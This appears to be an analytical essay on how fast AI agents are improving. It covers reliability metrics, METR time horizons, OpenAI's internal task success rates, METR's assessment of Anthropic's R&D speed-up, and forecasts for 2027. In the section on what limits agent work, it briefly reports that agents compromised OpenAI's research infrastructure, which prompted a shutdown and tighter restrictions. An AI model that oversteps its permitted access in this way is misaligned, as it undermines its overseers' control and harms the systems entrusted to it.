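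The puzzle also suits voting unusually well because it divides into tiny steps, each with one right answer a few tokens long, and the rule for choosing the next move is well known. An agent rebuilding a company's billing system has to decide on the steps itself. Voting on whole answers helps much less. When Sinha and colleagues used a majority vote on their long sums, the length that models could manage increased only slightly.

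For most work, then, recovery depends on errors being detectable. When a program crashes, the agent gets an error message and can try again. If the agent misreads a contract and writes a confident summary, there is no error message, and every later step builds on the misreading. Even an obvious error can do lasting damage if the agent can't undo it, such as permanently deleting the wrong emails.

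Detecting an error doesn't guarantee a good repair either. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) sorted 56 agent failures by cause on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. Some agents ran out of time because they "spiralled", trying one failed fix after another. Better training can help with this, and it may explain some of the growth in METR's horizons. Coding agents practise with tests and error messages, so RL rewards them for recovering from errors as well as for getting steps right the first time.

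### Does an agent that succeeds once succeed again?

An average score doesn't show whether an agent can do a particular job dependably. Suppose two agents both score 60%, but one always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while the other has a 60% chance of succeeding on every task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that the first agent is far easier to manage, because its owner can learn which jobs to give it.

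Researchers distinguish the two with a measure called pass^*k*, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts. With five attempts, the predictable agent still scores 60%, and the unpredictable one scores 8%. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses the same idea to sort tasks by whether an agent solves them always, sometimes or never.

METR's agents are more like the predictable one. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that an agent's repeated attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. So an agent typically fails on these tasks because its model can't do them, not because of a random slip that a second attempt would avoid. Retries therefore help less than they would if failures were random, but the agent is easier to plan around.

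Zhao also reports Merlet Echavarría's calculation of the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row. On average, this horizon was 2.3 times shorter than the usual single-attempt horizon on METR's original suite and 2.4 times shorter on the newer one. A constant failure rate would have made it four times shorter.

Some agents are much less consistent than others. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks under the same conditions, and the share of tasks whose results varied ranged from 18% for a GPT Sol model to 46% for a Claude Sonnet model. The average score hardly changed because tasks that went worse the second time offset those that went better. On a set of 87 tasks, Sonnet's results were steady on most tasks but varied widely on about a quarter of them, and a single run could not show which ones.

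An agent could make up for this by warning its user when it is unsure, but the CORE-Bench agents underestimated their own success. They succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of 32%. A user who checked every low-confidence result would have checked a lot of correct work.

Consistency also depends on the task. On CORE-Bench, where the best agents now get nearly everything right, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* found that the most accurate agent was also the most consistent. The agent tested on open research problems in *ResearchGym* (February 2026) was far less consistent. It sometimes did impressively well, but it beat the existing method in only 1 of 15 full runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. It could usually set up an experiment but often failed to finish it.

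There is less evidence on whether reliability is improving as fast as average performance. On METR's tasks, the two seemed to improve at the same rate up to early 2025. Ord notes that the 50% horizon was doubling every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. Over the next year, between the releases of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about twelvefold, from one hour to twelve, while the 80% horizon grew less than fivefold, from 15 minutes to 70. METR's change of task suite and the shape of its curve account for some of that difference, but probably not all of it, because the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon was already falling on the original suite.

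Agents are becoming more reliable, as McFadyen and colleagues also found. But METR's figures suggest that the maximum length of tasks agents can sometimes complete is growing faster than the maximum length of tasks they can usually complete.

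## Do the gains carry over from benchmarks to real work?

METR measures time horizons on tasks with a clear goal and a program that scores the result, and most paid work has neither. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure partly because it was unclear what rising benchmark scores meant in the real world. Expressing the scores as human working time made them easier to picture, but they still came from benchmark tasks.

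### How do benchmark tasks differ from a job?

METR lists five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones, which Witkin quotes in his critique of the horizon chart. Automatic scoring restricts the form an answer can take and leaves less room for value judgements. None of the tasks involves coordinating or competing with other agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize a single mistake.

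Benchmarks also leave out the context of a job. As Lee points out, a task at work often depends on other tasks, the goal may change halfway through, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was done well.

A benchmark based on the bill-splitting app would provide the faulty function and check the fix with hidden tests. At work, the developer starts with a complaint about a missing penny. Before writing any code, they may have to ask the restaurant who should pay the extra penny, find out whether the accounting software expects the old rounding, and plan the change so that it doesn't alter bills customers are already paying. Much of this information isn't written down, so they have to get it from other people.

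People also work faster in a setting they know. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the task's field might need as little as a tenth of the time. An agent that can do a ten-hour benchmark task may therefore be doing work that an experienced employee could finish in an hour.

Some newer benchmarks, such as OSWorld 2.0 with its messy documents and changing instructions, try to include more of this.

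### Why training favours tasks that a program can mark

Reinforcement learning and benchmarks both require a way to score each attempt, so the work that is easiest to train models on is also the easiest to benchmark. If a model improves faster on this work than on other work, its benchmark scores will overstate its general progress, even if nobody trained it on the test questions.

Feedback has to be fast as well as accurate. Software tests that run in one minute can grade 1,440 attempts a day on a single machine, but if it takes three months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, the same process gives four results a year. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, lists choosing a new research direction as an example of work where RL is hard to apply.

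Kinniment and colleagues included some tasks of this kind in METR's November 2026 update. They asked models to design evaluations and to score philosophical arguments. METR's staff found the evaluations useless, and the models scored the arguments worse than people did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

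Two tasks are too few to show how fast models' judgement is improving, and it may still be improving even though models are behind people today. Some of the skills models learn from RL on mathematics and code, such as checking work and abandoning a failed approach, should also help elsewhere. We don't yet know how much carries over, and the best way to find out is to look at how agents do on work that somebody needed done.

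### What happened when OpenAI's researchers used agents

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published its estimates of how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success at least doubled in both groups within seven months. Witkin argues that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many office workers. These figures don't settle that question, but they show that agents were improving on real research tasks while their benchmark scores rose.

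For its first report, in September, OpenAI had an AI agent classify the outcomes of these tasks and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably take. Nobody marked the results by hand or timed people on the tasks. OpenAI left out any task whose outcome was uncertain, and any point on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It revised its method for November, but the time bands still rest on estimates of human effort, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes.

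Leaving out uncertain outcomes brings back part of the problem with benchmarks. The work that is hardest to judge, such as deciding whether an odd experimental result is worth pursuing, is also the most likely to have an uncertain outcome. So although the September figures come from real work, they may provide little evidence about this kind of work.

Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. OpenAI's update and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on it, give these rates:

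| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running models for users) | 25% |

These rates don't compare tasks of equal length, so agents may do well at monitoring partly because the jobs are shorter or simpler. Still, a single average can hide large differences between kinds of work. A team that mainly needs agents to monitor training runs would have a very different experience from one that writes serving software.

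The differences also make the improvement since March harder to interpret. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. Suppose agents always complete 79% of monitoring jobs and 25% of serving-code jobs, and these are the only two kinds of task. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of the tasks, overall success rises from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the models.

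OpenAI's September report shows that technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates, grew notably between January and August, which may have raised the average. But researchers also began to delegate longer and more ambitious tasks, which could have lowered it. The published figures don't show which effect was larger, so the doubling is only a rough guide to how much the agents improved.

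The success rate also depends on requiring agents to finish without help. In the September report, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If that was still true in October, the 35% that agents completed alone was less than half of their successes, and the total including tasks completed with help was more than 70%. This is a loose estimate because OpenAI changed its method between the reports. An intervention could also be anything from a one-line hint to an hour of repairs.

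### Can agents do 16 minutes of work or two hours?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the best-known charts greatly overstate what agents can do. Using OpenAI's data, he estimates that its agents have an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes. Google DeepMind published a similar chart, covering a single period, with its Gemini 4 Argon model, and Naam puts the 80% horizon in that chart at about nine minutes.

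For a benchmark comparison, Naam uses a rule of thumb that links METR's horizons to the ECI. Among the models METR tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each gain of about five ECI points. Extended to current models, this rule gives a horizon of roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long as the one at the company, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times as long as the one there. By Naam's figures, the original *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, overestimates real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

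Part of the gap comes from the extrapolation. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times his figure for OpenAI, not 33 times, although Mythos Preview is older than the models OpenAI's researchers were using by October.

Another part of the gaps may come from whose working time is counted. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who knows the company's code, and METR's are for a capable outsider who takes up to ten times as long, the same task gets two very different lengths. Allowing for the full factor of ten would reduce the gaps from 33-fold and 41-fold to about threefold and fourfold. Naam knows about this difference and replies that the gaps are much larger than tenfold. They are, but the difference could still account for most of each gap. The insider's time is what matters to an employer, since that is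 the time an agent would save.

Naam also raised the success rates in OpenAI's data, because some tasks were ambiguous or impossible and some failures came from faulty tools. Such corrections matter most at high success rates. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall.

Mistakes by the classifier would have a similar effect. Suppose it misjudges one outcome in ten, in either direction. An agent that succeeds half the time would still appear to do so, but one that succeeds 88% of the time would appear to succeed only 80% of the time. These errors can therefore make the 80% horizon much too short while leaving the 50% horizon about right.

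The choice of curve also matters. OpenAI's two time bands allow a rough check if we take three and six hours as their typical lengths. The table compares METR's curve with Ord's formula, which assumes a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human. Ord's formula has one adjustable number, so it uses only the shorter band.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, METR's curve | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
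| 80% horizon, METR's curve | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 50% horizon, constant failure rate | 1 hour 25 minutes | 2 hours 41 minutes |
| 80% horizon, constant failure rate | 27 minutes | 52 minutes |

METR's curve gives an 80% horizon for October very close to Naam's 16 minutes. Assuming a constant failure rate gives a horizon three times as long, but fits OpenAI's data poorly. Under that assumption, an agent that completes 46% of three-hour tasks should complete 46% of 46%, or 21%, of six-hour tasks, but OpenAI reports 35%. Success falls more slowly with length than the assumption predicts, so a curve through both points also rises more slowly towards short tasks, which makes Naam's low figure plausible. The figure is uncertain mainly because neither of these bands contains tasks nearly as short as 16 minutes.

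As on METR's tasks, the curve may be so flat because some jobs are much harder than others. An 80% horizon of 16 minutes would then cover both jobs that agents do well even when they're much longer and jobs that agents can't yet be trusted with at all.

Naam's most important claim is that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. The growth rate matters because a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so agents would close it in less than two years if horizons on real work doubled every four months.

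The rough check with METR's curve gives a similar result. From March to October, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, which is close to METR's trend. The 80% horizon grew by only about 30%. Getting from 17 minutes to an eight-hour day at 80% takes nearly five doublings, which would take about 19 months at one doubling every four months, but more than seven years at the pace in the table. Two time bands and seven months of data are much too little to base a forecast on, but they show how much the timeline depends on which success rate people care about.

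Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, made a related objection in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* when METR published its result for Mythos Preview. He thinks a chart that requires only 50% success doesn't show whether models are reliable. He adds that software engineers may oversee projects lasting months or years, so even a model that could reliably do a day's work would cover only part of their job.

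An agent that succeeds about half the time can still be useful if its work is quick to check. Suppose an agent has a 46% chance of completing a job that would take a researcher three hours, and a failed attempt saves no time. On average the agent saves 83 minutes, minus the time spent checking the result. The researcher gains 73 minutes if the check takes ten minutes, but loses seven if it takes 90. The same agent can therefore be worth using for code with good tests but not for a report that someone has to verify line by line.

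### Why doesn't more code mean as much more software?

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Some difference is what one would expect if writing code is only part of the work. If coding takes up a share *s* of the time needed for a release and becomes *k* times faster, while everything else stays the same, then releases become faster by a factor of

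$$\frac{1}{(1 - s) + s/k}$$

A rise of 180% means *k* is 2.8. Releases then go up by 30% if coding was originally about 36% of the work. With that share, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, review it and test it with users.

Coding activity isn't the same as speed, though, and 180% is the top of a range. Developers may also be putting more code into each release, which would mean the release count understates the benefit. Or they may be writing code that nobody needs, in which case the activity count would overstate it.

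OpenAI expects a similar pattern in research. As agents take over some tasks, the ones that are hardest to automate take up more of researchers' time and increasingly determine how fast the work goes. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI's supply of compute had also grown greatly, so the record can't be credited to agents alone. The evidence that agents help with smaller problems is clearer. Researchers posted fewer requests in one of the main technical support channels, and one team stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments.

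People still supply most of the ideas. High-level planning makes up a tiny share of the text that OpenAI's agents write. Researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind the pretraining of GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). But for GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

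### What do the agents cost, and are they worth it?

At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, the median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October, up from about $1,500 in September. October's rate comes to $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI probably pays less because it runs its own models, but another company would have to pay roughly the list price for the same amount of use.

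The agents now run for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May. More than two-thirds of researchers run at least four agents at once at peak times. These numbers don't measure how much the agents achieve.

OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

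These answers suggest that researchers find the agents very useful, even though the agents fail at more than half of the longer tasks when left alone. The answers are weaker evidence about the agents' effect on output, because the choices were hypothetical, the respondents work for a company that sells such agents, and people can misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

### Is the model always what holds work back?

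Some limits come from the model itself, such as an inability to write correct serving code, and a new model can remove these quickly. Other limits ease more slowly, or not at all.

Human review can limit the gains. Some OpenAI researchers described agents' output as "AI slop" that needs close checking before anyone uses it at a larger scale. If an agent proposes three times as many changes and each takes as long to check as before, the reviewers become the bottleneck. A better model helps once people trust it enough to check less, which requires a record of reliable work. This is one reason progress at the 80% level may matter more to employers than progress at the 50% level.

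Limits on access and permissions can also slow work, and are sometimes tightened because agents have become more capable. After OpenAI discovered in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the system it used to run training tasks, then restored it with tighter restrictions. RL training fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. In August, early signs that GPT-6 Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities led to further restrictions, and the computing power allocated to models of its class fell by another 59% in a week. Researchers moved most of that computing power to other models, so the restrictions redirected their work more than they reduced it.

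Finally, people differ in how much they use the agents they already have. In October, the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by usage each used at least $23,000 of agent time a day, almost ten times the median, and their use was growing faster. Some of them may have work that suits agents better. But if part of the difference comes from habit and skill, many researchers could get more from current models by learning to divide up their work and check the results. This learning could take considerably longer outside AI companies, where fewer people have had this much practice and fewer tasks come with automatic tests.

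## Has overall progress slowed or sped up?

OpenAI's agents completed a larger share of its researchers' tasks in October 2026 than in March, but seven months of data from one company aren't enough to tell whether AI progress in general is getting faster. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers many companies' models over several years, so both sides of the dispute can check their expectations against it.

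### How the ECI turns scores into points

Epoch AI has results for many models on many benchmarks, but few models have taken all of them. It therefore uses a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty at the same time. A model with ability *θ* has an expected score on a benchmark with difficulty *b* of

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

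where *a* describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies the same kind of formula to individual mathematics questions.

The table shows two invented benchmarks, with difficulties of 140 and 170 and *a* = 0.1.

| Model's ability | Score on the easier benchmark | Score on the harder benchmark |
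|---|---|---|
| 130 | 27% | 2% |
| 140 | 50% | 5% |
| 150 | 73% | 12% |
| 160 | 88% | 27% |
| 170 | 95% | 50% |

The easier benchmark distinguishes well between weaker models and the harder one between stronger models, so the index can keep rising even after models score close to the maximum on the older tests.

The points are hard to interpret. Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, but it could have chosen any other two numbers. A model with 165 points is not 10% more capable than GPT-5, just as 22°C is not 10% hotter than 20°C. In the example, each 10-point gain multiplies a model's odds of success by about 2.7, but the index doesn't measure how much that gain is worth to anyone.

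Ability estimates are also less reliable when a model scores near the top of a benchmark. On the easier benchmark, a rise from 50% to 53% corresponds to about one point of ability, while a rise from 95% to 98% corresponds to more than nine, so a few faulty questions can change a high-scoring model's estimate a lot.

A steady rise in points can still mean very rapid growth in task length. By Naam's rule of thumb, the 80% time horizon doubles with every five points. At 15 points a year, task length grows eightfold each year, and at 30 points a year it would grow 64-fold.

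### What the index shows since 2023

Epoch AI gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a score of 125.8. OpenAI's o1 reached 142.3 in December 2024, and GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. The record rose by 16.5 points over the first period and 24.7 over the second, each about 21 months long, so the pace increased from about 9 points a year to about 14.

Epoch's own estimates use many more models. In one, with data to December 2025, the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. In a later one, with data to September 2026, it grew 14 points a year from September 2024. Progress therefore sped up in 2024 and has been fairly steady since.

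To find out what kind of speed-up this was, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the early part of each of four data series, then compared how well the curves predicted the next six months. The series were the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code.

The first three had clearly sped up. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the data best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as steeply. But several curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well, so the data couldn't rule out continuing acceleration.

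WeirdML showed no speed-up. It gives models no outside tools and five attempts to submit working code, conditions unlike those developers have been training for. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change. But the other three series consist largely of mathematics and programming, where RL works best, and progress elsewhere may have sped up less.

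### What did each side expect?

Few people made their forecasts in ECI points, so comparing them with the index takes some interpretation. If models still have many constraints that can be removed, the index should keep rising at its 2025 pace or faster. On the steady-trend view, the index will stay close to a straight line because each new advance replaces one that has run out.

If Ord is right about the cost of RL, the index should rise more slowly once RL takes up a large part of the training budget. If it then returned to its pace before o1, the faster period would have put it only about ten months ahead of the old trend.

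By September 2026 there was no sign of a slowdown. The record score on the index rose by 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, or almost 16 points a year. That doesn't refute Ord, who expects the slowdown from 2027 onwards. OpenAI's pretraining also seems to have started improving again in 2026, which could have hidden weaker returns to RL because the index combines every source of progress.

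### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The public index also misses the newest models, because companies use models internally before release and never release some of them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, covers such models. METR staff studied the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and had access to benchmark scores, training compute, headcount, and records of how staff used AI.

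METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all its evidence, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

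How fast progress appears depends partly on whether unreleased models are counted. Anthropic drew a line through its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and found that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. The next public release, Claude Opus 4.7, was only 1 point above the line. thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace hadn't changed.

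METR could also use results from three later models, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that including the new models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. Anthropic had published the earlier figure with its Haiku 5.5 model. Including the new models also made a lasting change of pace more plausible than a single jump.

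METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It also saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute that would stop progress within 12 months. It has little confidence in this second finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

### How firm is the factor of two?

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of models and the assumed difficulty of the tasks. Under other assumptions about difficulty, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

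Benchmark difficulty matters this much because it determines how far apart models' scores are on an index. Suppose an index shows a gain of 12 points in one year and 24 in the next, so the pace of progress seems to have doubled. The second gain depends mostly on the hardest benchmarks. If those are closer in difficulty to the older benchmarks than the index assumes, the second gain might be only 15 points, and the pace would have increased by a quarter. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes the newest models' scores less certain.

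The result also depends on which companies are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR gets a factor of 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the later rise look too steep, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

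AECI also consists of tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Passing such a test doesn't guarantee that the work is useful. METR's *Notes* summarises a March 2026 study of code that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. METR found that the projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of it. AECI could also understate progress, because it has sometimes grown more slowly than models' impact on real work.

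Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. METR worked from records and interviews and didn't test the unreleased models itself. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

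Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was helping.

METR took no payment for the work, but it depends on companies for access and notes that it could lose future access by criticizing redactions. Its findings weren't especially favourable to Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded Anthropic's August public risk report understated the speed-up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models may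 already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic now works at twice its old pace, it would be only about 20% faster than before without AI. METR is very unsure of the 80% figure, and Anthropic's staff had no agreed estimate. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

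The interviews show how AI could have this effect. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. But another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

In informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times as productive. METR gives these estimates little weight. Staff put little effort into their answers, and a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

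Output data suggest a smaller effect. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. METR's Kwa (2026) argues that, if a line of code is worth as much as before, this implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. He adds that others at METR disagree.

A simple economic model shows how the argument works. Suppose output is proportional to

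$$\text{code}^{\,s} \times \text{other work}^{\,1-s}$$

where *s* is the share of coding in the job. Eight times as much code then raises output by a factor of 8^*s*. That is 2 if coding is a third of the job, but 1.7 if it is a quarter. If agents write longer code than people do for the same purpose, the true factor is lower.

*My picture of the present in AI* gives lower figures, although for a slightly earlier period. It estimates that AI made research engineering about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026, and about 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic by the time it was written. Engineering is only part of research, so the effect on the pace of progress should have been smaller.

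### Did each company speed up only once?

The blogger nostalgebraist offered a different explanation in November 2026. In this account, each company's pace of progress doubled once, when it began training reasoning models on a large scale, and Anthropic's doubling came later than the others'. If so, METR measured Anthropic's late adoption of a method that other companies already used.

This would help explain why METR found a smaller speed-up across all developers. Suppose another company doubled its pace in September 2024. By October 2025 it would have been working at the faster pace for more than a year, so its average pace over METR's earlier period would be about 1.7 times its original pace. Its pace after October 2025 would then be only about 1.2 times that average. For a company that doubled its pace in October 2025, the same comparison gives 2. A mixture of the two kinds of company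 would give a figure in between, like METR's 1.4.

The account also fits Epoch AI's finding that reasoning models follow a steeper trend, and METR's view that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out this account, because scaling up RL adds little to total compute while RL is still a small part of it.

Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before METR's date for the change, so this account requires a long delay between that model and Anthropic's first large-scale training of this kind. Developers don't publish enough about their RL to confirm such a delay. This account also doesn't explain why METR, which saw some of the hidden data, gives AI most of the credit for the pace in October 2026.

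### Did money buy the extra speed?

Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue that spending and other inputs explain much of the speed-up. METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute as an explanation. A company can also hire more researchers, run more experiments, or pay for better training tasks, and each of these could speed up progress without help from AI.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. He points out that more revenue also means more money for compute.

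However, combined growth can speed up even if no single company's growth does. Todd finds that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Suppose the companies start at $10 billion and $1 billion and grow 3.5-fold and tenfold each year. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total. An index of the best model from any company can speed up in the same way when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

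The effects of spending and AI assistance are also hard to separate, because companies pay for AI assistance. If Anthropic spends an extra $1 billion on running agents and its research speeds up, the spending and the agents each explain part of the speedup. The difference matters for future progress because spending can't grow several-fold each year forever, whereas better agents could produce more research per dollar.

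### What would tell the explanations apart?

The explanations predict similar scores for the first year after a change and different ones later. The table shows this for an invented company whose models gained 12 points a year before the change. In the last row, the pace doubles at first and then rises by 50% each year.

| What happened | Gain in year 1 | Gain in year 2 | Gain in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
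| A single jump of 8 points, then the old pace | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| One lasting doubling of pace | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| AI keeps making research faster | 24 | 36 | 54 |

The difference between 20 and 24 points is too small for an index like AECI to measure reliably, but the gap would be much clearer by the end of the second year. METR's starting date was October 2025, so scores from 2027 should be far more informative than current ones.

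Comparing companies would help sooner. If nostalgebraist is right, a developer that starts large-scale reasoning training late should show its own doubling then, even if its staff make little use of AI. If AI assistance is the main cause, companies whose researchers use better agents should pull ahead of others with similar budgets. If spending is the main cause, the pace should follow headcount and experiment compute, and should drop when their growth slows.

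The most direct evidence would come from a company giving some teams its newest internal model and others last year's, then comparing their experimental results after three months. OpenAI's restrictions on its agents in the summer of 2026 were a rough version of this test, but they also disrupted training, so the effect of limiting the agents is hard to isolate.

### Can AI research replenish the supply of easy improvements?

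The argument that the easy gains are gone depends on the effort needed to find new ones staying roughly the same. An improvement is "easy" if its expected benefit outweighs the effort of trying it, so more improvements become worth trying when each attempt takes less effort.

An idea with a 2% chance of saving a company $100,000 is worth $2,000 on average. If a researcher who costs $1,500 a day needs two days to test it, the test costs $3,000, which is more than the idea is worth. If an agent can do most of the work for $200 and the researcher spends an hour checking it, the test costs about $400. A company may have thousands of ideas like this that it never tried, as the researcher at Anthropic described.

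Those ideas could run out too, because a fall in the cost of testing from $3,000 to $400 happens once, and the company then works through everything that has become worthwhile. The supply will keep growing only if agents keep getting better or cheaper and can help with the harder ideas that remain. Compute can also become the limit, because testing a change to pretraining requires training a model, no matter how quickly an agent writes the code.

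Naam (2026), in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the loop in which AI improves itself would have to be five to ten times stronger to keep itself going. A simple calculation shows what a loop of that strength would do. Suppose each gain in AI leads to a further gain *f* times as large, which leads to another, and so on. The total is

$$1 + f + f^2 + f^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - f}$$

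as long as *f* is below 1. If the loop is now a tenth to a fifth as strong as it needs to be, *f* is 0.1 to 0.2, and the feedback adds 11 to 25% to the original gain. If *f* reached 1, the gains would never shrink.

Naam published this in September, before METR's report, and also argued that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. If METR is right about the size and cause of the speedup, a doubling of pace at one company is a larger effect than his argument suggests. But it doesn't show that *f* is close to 1, because an assistant can make researchers twice as fast without the resulting models making them twice as fast again. METR also found that AI can't yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described early signs that this could change soon.

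### Forecasts for 2027 and beyond

Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+" because further RL and longer reasoning will cost too much to continue at the recent rate. His forecast depends on compute remaining the main source of progress. Faster algorithmic progress, with or without help from AI, could postpone or prevent the slowdown.

Anthropic said in June 2026 that, if the trend holds, AI systems could in 2027 be capable of tasks that take a person weeks. Progress wouldn't have to accelerate further for this to happen. In METR's tests, Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours in March 2026. The table shows when horizons would reach longer tasks from that starting point at two rates of growth, assuming a 40-hour working week.

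| Task length | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| 2 weeks | December 2026 | July 2027 |
| 4 weeks | April 2027 | February 2028 |

Even at the slower rate, models would reach two-week tasks during 2027, so Anthropic and Ord could both be right. However, these horizons are for a 50% success rate on tasks that a program can grade. An employer who needs dependable work on messier projects would have to wait longer.

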